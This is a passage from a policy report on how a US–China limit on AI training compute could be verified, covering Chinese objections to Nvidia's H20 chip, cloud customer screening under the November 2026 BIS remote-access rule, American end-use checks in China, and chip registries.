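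Chinese security specialists raise the harder problem that they cannot check any of these assurances themselves. Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Chinese media that most of the H20's design is secret and that its key drivers and firmware are closed-source. Outsiders would therefore struggle to reverse-engineer it quickly. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, told *Global Times* that updates are another risk. Drivers for AI chips are complicated and change from time to time, and customers can rarely examine every new version. Even if an inspector confirmed that a chip could only answer pings, the next update might add another function. Zhou also said that American intelligence agencies could plant a backdoor without the manufacturer's cooperation.

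That last suggestion became more plausible in August 2025, when Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that were under investigation and at high risk of diversion to China (Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*). Reuters could not establish how common the practice was. Nvidia responded that it does not install secret tracking devices in its products, and Dell said it was unaware of any trackers in its shipments.

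The trackers are poor evidence about the H20. Agents had hidden them in shipments, so they showed nothing about what Nvidia had built into its chips. They also followed goods that smugglers might divert, whereas the H20 was a legal export. But Dell's answer illustrates Zhou's point. A manufacturer can truthfully deny knowledge of a tracker that its own government has planted, and a clause about what the Chip Security Act requires would not stop the government from planting one. American law requires investigators to get either a warrant or the company's consent, but a Chinese buyer has no say in either.

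### What happened to sales

The H20 sold badly after the summons. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* reports that the Chinese government was unenthusiastic about the chip and wary of American control over its supply of advanced chips. In November 2025 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that H20 sales were only about $50 million in the latest quarter. She attributed the lack of expected orders to geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

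The more powerful H200 is a useful comparison. After a summit with Xi in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and the US began reviewing licence applications individually in January 2026. The press also reported that month that Beijing was clearing purchases, but deliveries took until the summer. China let the first chips in under case-by-case import licences, and each buyer had to keep most of its American-approved allowance outside the mainland (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In Nvidia's quarter to 26 July, H200s shipped to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*.

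Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the following quarter, and several large Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each (The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). By early November, though, about 600,000 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). That many chips running in parallel for 100 days could complete about twenty training runs of 10^26 FLOP, so Beijing was giving up a great deal of computing that Chinese companies wanted. On 17 November Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

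### Four possible objections

China might have objected to the H20 for any of four reasons, and each would have different consequences for an agreement:

- *American origin.* China distrusts anything that comes from an American company.
- *One-sided obligation.* China objects to checks that apply to its chips and not to American ones.
- *Remote control.* China fears that outsiders could disable the chips or take data from them.
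- *Dependence.* China does not want its AI industry to rely on foreign suppliers, whatever the chips contain.

The H20's American origin cannot fully explain China's objection to it, because China admitted some H200s, which are also American. In October 2026, a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s despite being on a US export blacklist (AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026)). One university's purchase does not establish government policy, but this buyer had more reason than most to fear an American tracker.

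The public statements focus mainly on remote control. The CAC raised remote shutdown, and ten days before the summons the Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers might use backdoors to control devices or collect data. But if this fear alone had decided policy, Beijing should have resisted the H200 as much as the H20, since both are Nvidia Hopper chips and customers run both with Nvidia's software. Beijing may have resisted the H200 less partly because Nvidia sells it worldwide, which makes it riskier to build in a shutdown switch aimed at China. It may also have thought the H200 worth the risk because it is a better chip. Yuyuantiantian put the H20's computing power at only about 20% of the H100's, which the H200 roughly equals.

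China's concern about relying on American technology explains more of what it did than its concern about tracking does. It accounts for the small, case-by-case imports of the H200 and for the stockpile in Hong Kong, which Reuters attributed to Beijing's reluctance to increase that reliance. It also fits the timing of the H20 dispute, because Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply after Bessent and Lutnick presented it as a way to hold Huawei back. The Ministry of State Security suggested that the most sensitive users could switch to domestic chips. Yuyuantiantian called the H20 outdated and said it fell short of a Chinese energy-efficiency standard, and no promise about tracking would address either complaint.

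China's fear of remote control and its wish to depend less on foreign chips are hard to separate completely, because making its own chips reduces both the risk of a hidden kill switch and the risk of a supplier refusing to sell. The record supports dependence as the best explanation of Chinese policy, though remote control was also a real concern, and one that officials had reason to emphasise.

Nobody has tested whether China would drop its objection if the obligation applied to both countries. The CAC complained about features that American lawmakers wanted in exported chips, but it did not say that it would accept them if chips in American data centres had them too. Washington has never offered this. China reportedly insisted on reciprocity in the September 2026 talks, but that was about reporting AI incidents.

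The H20 dispute is weak evidence that China would reject every location check in an AI agreement, but much stronger evidence that it would reject a system that depends on firmware only Nvidia can read and update. A system that covered Huawei's chips in China would avoid this dependence, since China would not have to buy anything from its rival.

### Chinese statements on verification

As of November 2026, no Chinese official appears to have said publicly whether Beijing would accept location checks under a reciprocal agreement. Official statements still concern American restrictions. On 12 November, for example, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded to American espionage allegations connected with Nvidia by accusing Washington of inventing spy stories as a pretext for a "technological blockade" (The New Indian Express' *China says US using spy claims to justify technology 'blockade'*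 (2026)). She did not discuss verification.

The H20 dispute contains the closest thing to a Chinese position. By asking Nvidia for supporting material, the CAC implied that evidence could settle the matter, but it didn't specify in its statement what evidence would be enough. Liu's comments are more useful to a negotiator because they identify secret designs and closed firmware as the obstacles to an independent check.

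## Cloud customer screening and remote-access rules

A Chinese company that cannot legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip may still be able to rent one. It can, for example, open an account with a cloud company in Malaysia, send its data and software over the internet, and download the trained model. The chip stays in Malaysia, so a location check such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would not detect this. To close this gap, American officials have had to regulate who uses a chip as well as where it is.

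The gap came from how export law defined an export. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A customer who only runs jobs on someone else's machine receives no hardware. Sales of advanced chips, by contrast, have required a licence since November 2023 if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, according to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm. A supplier in Singapore therefore needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's local subsidiary, but generally did not need one to rent it the same chips.

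### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, built its business on renting chips to Chinese companies. Alice Huang founded it in 2023. Nvidia approved it within four days, and it became the chipmaker's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

Reuters reviewed internal records of Megaspeed's dealings in 2024 and 2025. They list about $13.3 billion in contracts and other transactions, although The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that the total includes deposits, loans and overlapping entries. One frequent customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore-registered company owned by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A $1.1 billion supplement among the Apex deals would have added 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity. One petaflop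 is 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100, so this equals roughly 45,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, they could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 65 days. If the figure refers to 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, in which chips are faster, the same run in 16-bit arithmetic would take several months or longer.

The Megaspeed records omit the facts a Verifier would most want. They do not identify the end users or show whether Chinese companies used the chips remotely, according to the Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Reuters also could not establish which of the deals Megaspeed had fulfilled.

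Investigators also suspect Megaspeed of sending chips to China, and screening its customers would not prevent that. Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in early 2026 at the FBI's request and found empty server racks and no AI chips (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The US blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex on 23 November, citing the risk of diversion. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of American rules.

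### How customer screening works

Customer screening, also called know-your-customer or KYC, means checks by a cloud company on who is renting its computing. Banks have long done something similar to detect money laundering. A full check has six parts:

1. *Identity.* The cloud company collects a name, address, contact details and source of payment, then compares them with official documents and government blacklists.
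2. *Ownership.* It traces the customer's shareholders up to the ultimate parent. A check of Apex's address would show only Singapore, while a check of its ownership would lead to Alibaba.
3. *Location.* It looks at where the customer logs in from. Internet addresses give a rough answer, but a customer can hide behind a server in another country.
4. *Size of the job.* It multiplies the number of chips by the time the customer used them and by their speed. Billing systems already record the first two.
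5. *Record-keeping.* It stores the results long enough for an investigator to use them.
6. *Reporting.* It tells the government about customers or jobs above some threshold.

Tracing ownership can take a lot of work. Megaspeed alone had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). A customer that wants to hide its parent can also register a new company in days.

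Measuring the size of a job is easier, but a customer can divide the work. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, in case of a crash. A customer could split a training run equally among three cloud companies by moving the checkpoint from one to the next. Each company would then see a job only a third as large as the real one.

### The American rules from 2024 to 2026

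The Commerce Department proposed a national screening system in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep the records for two years after an account closed, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal rested partly on Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

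In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI diffusion rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule revised the controls on chips and added one on the weights of certain advanced models, meaning the numbers a model learns in training. A cloud company risked liability if a customer trained a controlled model and exported it without a licence. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised cloud companies to ask customers whether they intended to export the model. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

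Screening returned in January 2026 as a condition of selling H200s to China. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the licence terms cover the buyer's procedures for keeping out unauthorised remote users. According to the regulatory tracker PolicyRisk, exporters must also give BIS a list of intended remote users that are in China or seven other places, or have parent companies there.

Congress has been working on a broader law. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that the House has passed a bill from Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted first, announcing a remote-access rule in mid-November. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction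 of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* quotes Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, who called this unprecedented and took it as proof that Commerce had resisted the rule. A country relying on American cloud reports would have reason to worry about how often the requirements change.

### The November 2026 rule

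The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) creates two licence requirements that affect cloud companies. The first applies worldwide. A company needs a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS will consider applications case by case.

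The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after its chips arrive. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

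The second requirement covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The new rule took effect on 19 November and formally rescinds the diffusion rule. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

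The threshold for "significant" computing is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

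The threshold is low compared with a large training run. In 100 days, 750 such chips running at 40% of peak speed would complete about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly one-fortieth of a 10^26 FLOP run. Data centres that share work over a network count together, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by using several buildings. But TPP measures only how fast the chips could run, so inspectors would also need to know how many hours a customer used them to verify a ceiling on training runs.

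### What cloud records could add to a treaty

Location checks cannot distinguish one large training run from ten small ones. A cloud company's records could help, because they show which customers had the chips and for how long. If ten unrelated customers each rented 2,900 of a data centre's 29,000 chips for 100 days, none of them could have done the large run without using the others' chips. If one customer rented all 29,000, an inspector would know to question that customer.

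Billing records are especially good at clearing small customers. Suppose a company rents 5,000 chips for 100 days. Even if they ran without a pause at their full 8-bit speed of 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, the total would be:

5,000 × 100 × 86,400 × 2 × 10^15 ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is below a ceiling of 10^26, so the Verifier would not need to know what the company was computing. The calculation only works if the company used no chips elsewhere. For larger customers, the Verifier could use the records to work out a maximum, but not how much of the time went on training and how much on answering users' questions. Finding that out would require evidence about the workload itself, which researchers hope to provide without exposing the customer's work.

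The largest gap in customer screening is computing that nobody rents. Google trains models on its own chips, and a government can run a secret programme in its own data centres, so neither has a customer to screen. A treaty could require companies to record their internal jobs as if they were customers' jobs, but this would not help with a data centre that the state had never declared.

Cloud companies also have little incentive to scrutinize their best customers. A company that expected billions of dollars from Apex would lose that revenue if it concluded that Apex was a prohibited customer. American export law discourages deliberate ignorance by treating awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, and BIS can punish companies that depend on American chips. Under a treaty, though, cloud records would have the same weakness as chip keys, because either government could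 order its own companies to falsify them, for example to hide a military project.

Even accurate records create a problem, because they reveal confidential information about customers. A list of large customers, with dates and chip counts, would show which laboratories were preparing a new model and how much they were spending on it. It might also identify a defence contractor or reveal that a company had run out of money. Customers who accept that their cloud company knows these things may object strongly to a rival government knowing them.

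### What a reciprocal version would need

Both countries would first have to define a reportable job in the same way. A threshold in chips would be unfair because Nvidia's and Huawei's differ in speed, so total FLOP over a fixed period would work better. The threshold would have to be well below the ceiling because customers can split a run among cloud companies. With a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP and a reporting threshold of 10^25, a customer would need more than ten companies to complete a forbidden run without triggering a report. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would raise that number to more than a hundred, but it would also expose many more ordinary businesses, since renting 1,000 H100-class chips for a month would be enough to require a report.

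China would need to impose matching duties on its own clouds, including Alibaba's and Huawei's. Identity checks should be easy, since large Chinese cloud companies already require real-name registration. Reports on the size of computing jobs would be more sensitive, as would any duty on a Chinese company to disclose work for the state. The United States would also need a new law or rule because, according to its summary, the November rule applies the remote-access licence only to overseas data centres. It creates no reporting system for the clouds in Virginia and Texas that China would most want to check.

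Each government could protect customers by publishing only totals, such as the number of jobs above the threshold and the computing they used, but the other side would have no way to check them. Sealing the individual records might work better. The cloud company would add a secret random number to each record, compute a hash (a short string that changes completely if anyone alters the record), and give the Verifier only the hash. If a dispute arose later, the company could reveal only the disputed record and its random number, and the Verifier could recompute the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the record.

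A company could seal a record that contains a false figure. Inspectors could catch some false figures by comparing the records with the hardware. A data centre with 29,000 chips has 2.9 million chip-days available in 100 days. If its customer records account for only 2 million, the owner has to explain the other 900,000 as idle time, repairs or its own work. The comparison depends on an accurate count of the chips, so cloud records would work best alongside location checks.

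Sealed records also make it harder to notice when one customer uses several clouds, because the random numbers hide the match. The random numbers are needed because without them a Verifier could hash the name of every known company and see which appeared in the list. Someone would therefore have to compare the names in confidence. Each government could do this for its own clouds, but a customer that rented from both Alibaba and Microsoft would go unnoticed unless a joint body compared the two lists.

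### Could Chinese inspectors use the American records?

The existing American records would be of little use to Chinese inspectors, even if Washington handed them over. The November rule makes companies investigate customers with Chinese owners, so the files will mostly describe Chinese companies, while a Chinese inspector would want to know what OpenAI or Google had trained. The exemption for American companies in the five named countries involves reports, but these cover shipments of chips and do not show what the chips were later used to compute.

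Washington would also be reluctant to share these files because they could show Beijing which subsidiaries American investigators had connected to a Chinese parent, and which they had missed. American export law generally keeps licence information confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Cloud customers who supplied their details for a licence could fairly complain if those details went to a foreign government for another purpose.

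Chinese companies have their own reasons to fear such a record. Days after the November blacklisting, the data-centre operator DayOne cut ties with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). A company that honestly reported a large job under a treaty might worry about similar treatment if BIS saw the report. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures when BIS announced the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China's Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. Beijing could approve this, but it would probably want a guarantee that treaty reports could not lead to sanctions.

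The methods are easier to reuse than the files. Cloud companies that have learned to trace ownership and measure computing jobs for BIS could do the same for a treaty, using new forms that cover American customers equally. The Commerce Department already handles both export-control and treaty reporting. It collects reports on nuclear activities from American companies under the Additional Protocol, an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) lists the department's latest request for comments on the forms. The agreement lets the United States withhold activities of direct national security significance. A compute limit could not allow such a broad exception, because military training runs are among the things each side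 would most want to detect.

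## American end-use checks inside China

Cloud screening depends on what companies know and are willing to report, but in an end-use check an official visits the declared user of an exported item to see whether they have it and are using it for the declared purpose. American officials have made these visits in China since 1998 with the Chinese government's consent. The visits are the best evidence of what China will accept from foreign inspectors and what it wants in return.

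### How a check works

BIS makes some checks before an export and some after it. A pre-licence check tests whether the buyer is a genuine business with a plausible use for the goods. A post-shipment verification tests whether the goods arrived and what the buyer is doing with them. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how a post-shipment verification should work:

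1. Specialists at BIS use shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to pick out risky exports.
2. An export control officer visits the buyer and asks to see the goods.
3. A specialist rates the result. "Favorable" means that the buyer is complying, "unfavorable" means that something is wrong, and "unverified" means that the officer could not finish the check.
4. A supervisor reviews the rating. After a bad one, BIS should put the buyer on an internal watch list or open an investigation.

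The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2022 counts 1,151 end-use checks in 54 countries, all but 84 of them after shipment. Export control officers at seven American embassies and consulates, including those in Beijing and Hong Kong, carried out about 64% of them. Temporary officers, special agents, analysts and commercial diplomats carried out the rest.

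### The understanding of 2004

For years China refused these visits as an infringement of its sovereignty. It agreed to them in June 1998, when President Clinton was in Beijing for a summit and American companies were selling China a growing number of powerful computers. Congressional critics thought the terms useless because, they said, Beijing treated American requests as non-binding and allowed no check more than six months after a computer arrived. A Chinese ministry also insisted on carrying out the check itself, with American embassy staff attending only by invitation.

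The visits still went ahead. Under Norman Mineta, commerce secretary from 2000 to 2001, the Bureau of Export Administration (BIS's name until 2002) announced its hundredth check in China. Most of the checks were on high-performance computers. The bureau said the agreement had taken more than 15 years to reach.

Friction continued until April 2004, when the Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce exchanged letters known as the End-Use Visit Understanding. The understanding set procedures for visits and gave the two ministries a way to discuss problems, according to an official summary, *JCCT outcomes and signing descriptions* (2004). In October 2004, Kenneth Juster, who then ran BIS, said that his teams were visiting sites on the agreed schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversions (USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004)).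 He did not say how much notice the Chinese ministry received or what its officials did during a visit. A host that chooses the date and escorts the inspector can influence much of what the inspector sees.

Juster made clear that China, like other countries, could expect more flexible licensing only if it gave American officials access. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the understanding in its annual report as a way to increase controlled exports to China, which already received more approved licences than any other country that year (1,336, worth $528 million). In a joint review in 2006, the two ministries called full implementation "essential" to high-technology trade, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006). China did not get visits to American companies, and may not have asked for them.

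In 2007 BIS launched the Validated End-User programme, which let Chinese companies it had vetted in advance receive certain goods without a separate licence for each export. BIS described on-site reviews of these companies as critical, but it launched the programme before China had agreed to them, which left BIS with less to bargain with. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the early launch and called for the programme to be suspended (FreightWaves' *GAO calls on Commerce to suspend VEU program*). By then BIS had approved five companies and was trying to review them under the 2004 understanding.

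### The sixty-day deadlines

The arrangement later broke down. Matthew Axelrod, then head of enforcement at BIS, told the Senate that Beijing had allowed no checks for more than two years before October 2022 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears*). That month, BIS adopted a policy for cases where a host government's inaction blocked a check. After 60 days, BIS would begin the process of adding the company to the Unverified List, and after another 60 days, the process of adding it to the Entity List (Thompson Hine, *BIS Adds 31 Chinese Entities to Its Unverified List*, 2022).

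The Unverified List names foreign companies whose legitimacy BIS has been unable to confirm. Exporters can still supply these companies, but they cannot use licence exceptions and must get a signed statement from the buyer for goods that need no licence. The Entity List is stricter because exporters need a licence for any goods specified in a company's entry, and BIS often presumes it will refuse the application.

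The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) explicitly allowed the bureau to penalise a company for circumstances "outside of its own control". It added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. For companies already on the list, the second 60-day period began immediately, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

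The threat worked largely through the companies. Pan reported in *Tech war* that listed Chinese organisations began asking American officials for checks themselves. Within two months Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, said that the Chinese ministry had become "more forthcoming". He added that BIS had seen such changes of attitude before and would have to wait to see whether this one lasted (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China, Expects No Big Changes* (2022)).

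Visits did increase. Axelrod counted more than 90 checks in China between the new policy and his Senate testimony, and the total had passed 130 by January 2024 (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024)). The inspector general's figures, which include Hong Kong, also rise sharply:

| Fiscal year (October to September) | Post-shipment verifications approved |
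|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 |
| 2021 | 84 |
| 2022 | 62 |
| 2023 | 238 |
| 2024 | 174 |

The 230 approvals from 2020 to 2022 seem to conflict with Axelrod's statement that China allowed no checks for more than two years. Many may have been for checks in Hong Kong, and BIS can approve a check that never takes place. Axelrod may also have exaggerated slightly. On the day it announced the new policy, BIS removed nine Chinese organisations from the Unverified List because it had verified them, so it must already have had satisfactory evidence about them. They included the drug manufacturer Wuxi Biologics, Wuxi Turbine Blade and the Hefei Institutes of Physical Science.

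BIS removed another 27 organisations from the list after verifying them under the new policy, according to a law firm's note, *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. The penalty seems to have been the main cause of the change, because Estevez noticed the change before Beijing had dropped its strictest pandemic rules, and companies could see that cooperation got others off the list. The end of China's pandemic restrictions probably made visits easier too.

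When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited China in August 2023, American officials set out what they expected from end-use checks and rejected Chinese requests to relax restrictions on advanced technology (Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China* (2023)). Washington had offered more trade in return for access for these checks in 2004, but by 2023 granting access mainly protected individual companies from losing the trade they still had.

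### How well BIS uses its access

In fiscal year 2024, BIS approved 174 post-shipment verifications, or roughly one for every 10,000 of the about 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong. This ratio makes coverage look worse than it is, because most exports are harmless and BIS picks the risky ones to check.

BIS's failures after it selected checks are harder to excuse. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that 99 of the 642 verifications BIS approved over the five years were still open in the computer system. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, which covered goods worth $1.75 million. It had carried out most of the other 76 but had not closed them on time, and 38 had been open for more than a year. Thirteen Chinese parties with bad results were missing from the watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the system could not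 flag overdue checks.

BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but disputed their conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, pointing out that they had examined only one part of it. Twenty years earlier, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2006) had already told BIS to make sure its enforcement officers monitored licence conditions requiring post-shipment verification.

### Checks on AI chips

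The audit's public version conceals which goods the missed visits concerned, so readers cannot tell how many involved AI chips. A November 2026 investigation by *The New York Times* suggests that checks on chip buyers are weak. Reporters visited the addresses of two Chinese companies that Washington had cleared to buy Nvidia's H200 and found empty offices. Receptionists there did not know the companies (Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*). Many of the companies' executives had links to other firms that the US had sanctioned for supplying the Chinese military.

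A company may keep its chips in a data centre far from its registered address, so an empty office does not prove diversion. But a pre-licence check should establish whether the buyer is a real business. Either BIS visited these addresses and missed or accepted what the reporters later found, or it did not visit and approved some of the most sensitive exports to China based on paperwork.

More money would help, but IAPS doubts that even the $450 million the Trump administration asked Congress to give BIS for the 2027 fiscal year would be enough for the bureau's workload. IAPS considers on-site inspection effective but too expensive for routine use, and would reserve it for high-risk exports.

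Inspecting large data centres should be more efficient than following millions of parcels. Suppose a company declares 29,000 chips at one site but has moved 5,000 elsewhere. An inspector who checks 16 serial numbers, chosen at random from the declared list, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing:

1 − (24,000 ÷ 29,000)^16 ≈ 0.95

The calculation assumes that the owner cannot bring the chips back before the visit or put false serial numbers on substitutes. A long notice period would undermine that assumption.

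A visit would not reveal what the chips had computed. American weapons-laboratory officials warned in 1998 that users could easily conceal what they were doing with a powerful computer. Inspectors could study the computer's internal records, but this took expertise and was far more intrusive than confirming that the machine was there.

### Would China accept visits under a compute limit?

China has admitted foreign inspectors when it risked losing something it wanted by refusing. Under export controls, this was usually a particular company's access to American goods. The company could press the Chinese government to schedule a visit, and it benefited directly when BIS took it off a list.

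A compute limit would instead offer China American restraint. China as a whole would benefit, but the companies that opened their data centres would bear the burden and might prefer to have no limit at all. Alibaba would have little reason to lobby for an inspection that mainly led OpenAI to train a smaller model. Both governments would have to order their companies to cooperate, and each would do so only if it valued the other's restraint enough.

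The threat of being put on the Entity List would also be less effective, because listing hurts companies that need American chips but not those that use Huawei's. Beijing has already held back imports of H200s that Washington was willing to sell. If the United States still used the list to punish treaty violations, China would have good reason to see the inspections as disguised export enforcement.

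The deadlines would have to be much shorter too. Under the 2022 policy, a government could stall for 120 days before BIS moved to put a company on the Entity List. In that time, 29,000 H100-class chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP before any inspector arrived. The parties could instead agree to assume that the chips at any site that kept inspectors out had run at peak speed since the inspectors first asked to enter. A site with 29,000 chips would be counted as reaching 10^26 FLOP after 40 days, so its owner would have a reason to admit inspectors before then. This would be milder than ending the agreement over a delay, but it would only work for sites that the parties had declared.

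Visits would also have to be reciprocal. According to its annual report, BIS already helps administer American compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and international inspectors visit American chemical plants under that treaty. So the United States can accept foreign inspection of private industry, though it has never had to accept inspection of the data centres where its companies train their best models.

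BIS uses intelligence reports to choose whom to visit and passes bad results to criminal investigators. A Chinese company that admits an export control officer may therefore be helping to build a case against itself, so treaty inspectors would need a separate chain of command.

China could also ask for visits of its own before any AI agreement exists. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* gives the commerce ministry oversight of which foreign users may receive sensitive Chinese goods. Beijing has banned exports of such goods to American military users since December 2024, and it has a watch list similar to the Unverified List, although it had published no names by October 2025 (Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*). It therefore has reason to check that an American factory buying Chinese rare earths is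 not supplying the Pentagon. If the two commerce ministries exchanged a few such visits, they could settle practical matters such as notice, escorts and access to records where the stakes are lower than in an AI data centre.

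## Sales and factory records, and the chips they miss

An inspector who picks serial numbers at random from a declared list can only find problems with chips that are on the list. This is a problem from the first day of a limit on holdings, because the parties must agree how many chips each already has before they can tell whether either has too many. Several kinds of export-control records could help with this starting count, but officials designed them to catch forbidden sales, so they describe some chips in detail and others hardly at all.

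### Records that export control creates

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a company that wants to sell H200s to China to report the chip's processing speed, memory bandwidth and peak power use. An independent American laboratory must also test samples before export. Because exports to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number of the same chips shipped to customers in the United States, the company must report that number too. A Chinese inspector would want this kind of American figure, but companies only have to report it for models they have asked to sell to China, and the best American chips are too fast to qualify.

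Customs offices on both sides of a border record the same trade, so investigators can compare their figures. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though differences in how the two offices classify goods could explain some of it.

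Customs data are much less useful for counting individual chips. The American research non-profit C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth only about $13.4 million in total, partly because the analysts counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents. The US government has asked for better records. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that the United States wanted his country to monitor every Nvidia shipment it received, according to Fortune (2025).

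Factories provide the closest thing to a registry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires them to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless good evidence shows otherwise. BIS introduced the rule because customers could misstate a chip's performance, and the factory often could not check. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a trusted packager, the company that joins a processor to its memory, can overcome the presumption by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

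The presumption also does not apply to chips from designers that BIS has approved, or from other designers that meet its criteria and agree to share information. For the second group, factories send BIS a quarterly report with the designer, the product, the model number if known, and the quantity sold. But Nvidia, AMD and Google's parent Alphabet are on the approved list, so the reports leave out the designers of most of the world's AI chips. The omission may grow, because designers have until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, and BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) anticipates about 20 more on the list. A treaty would have to remove the exemption, since China would most want to count chips from the trusted American companies.

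### From sales records to a shared registry

A shared registry would list every AI chip covered by an agreement, with its serial number, model, owner and site. Existing sales ledgers could supply many of the first entries. New chips would enter as they moved through the supply chain:

1. The factory reports how many processors it has made.
2. The packager reports how many it received and how many finished chips it produced, with their serial numbers.
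3. The server manufacturer records which chips went into which server and who bought it.
4. The owner declares the site, and later reports any move, sale or scrapping.

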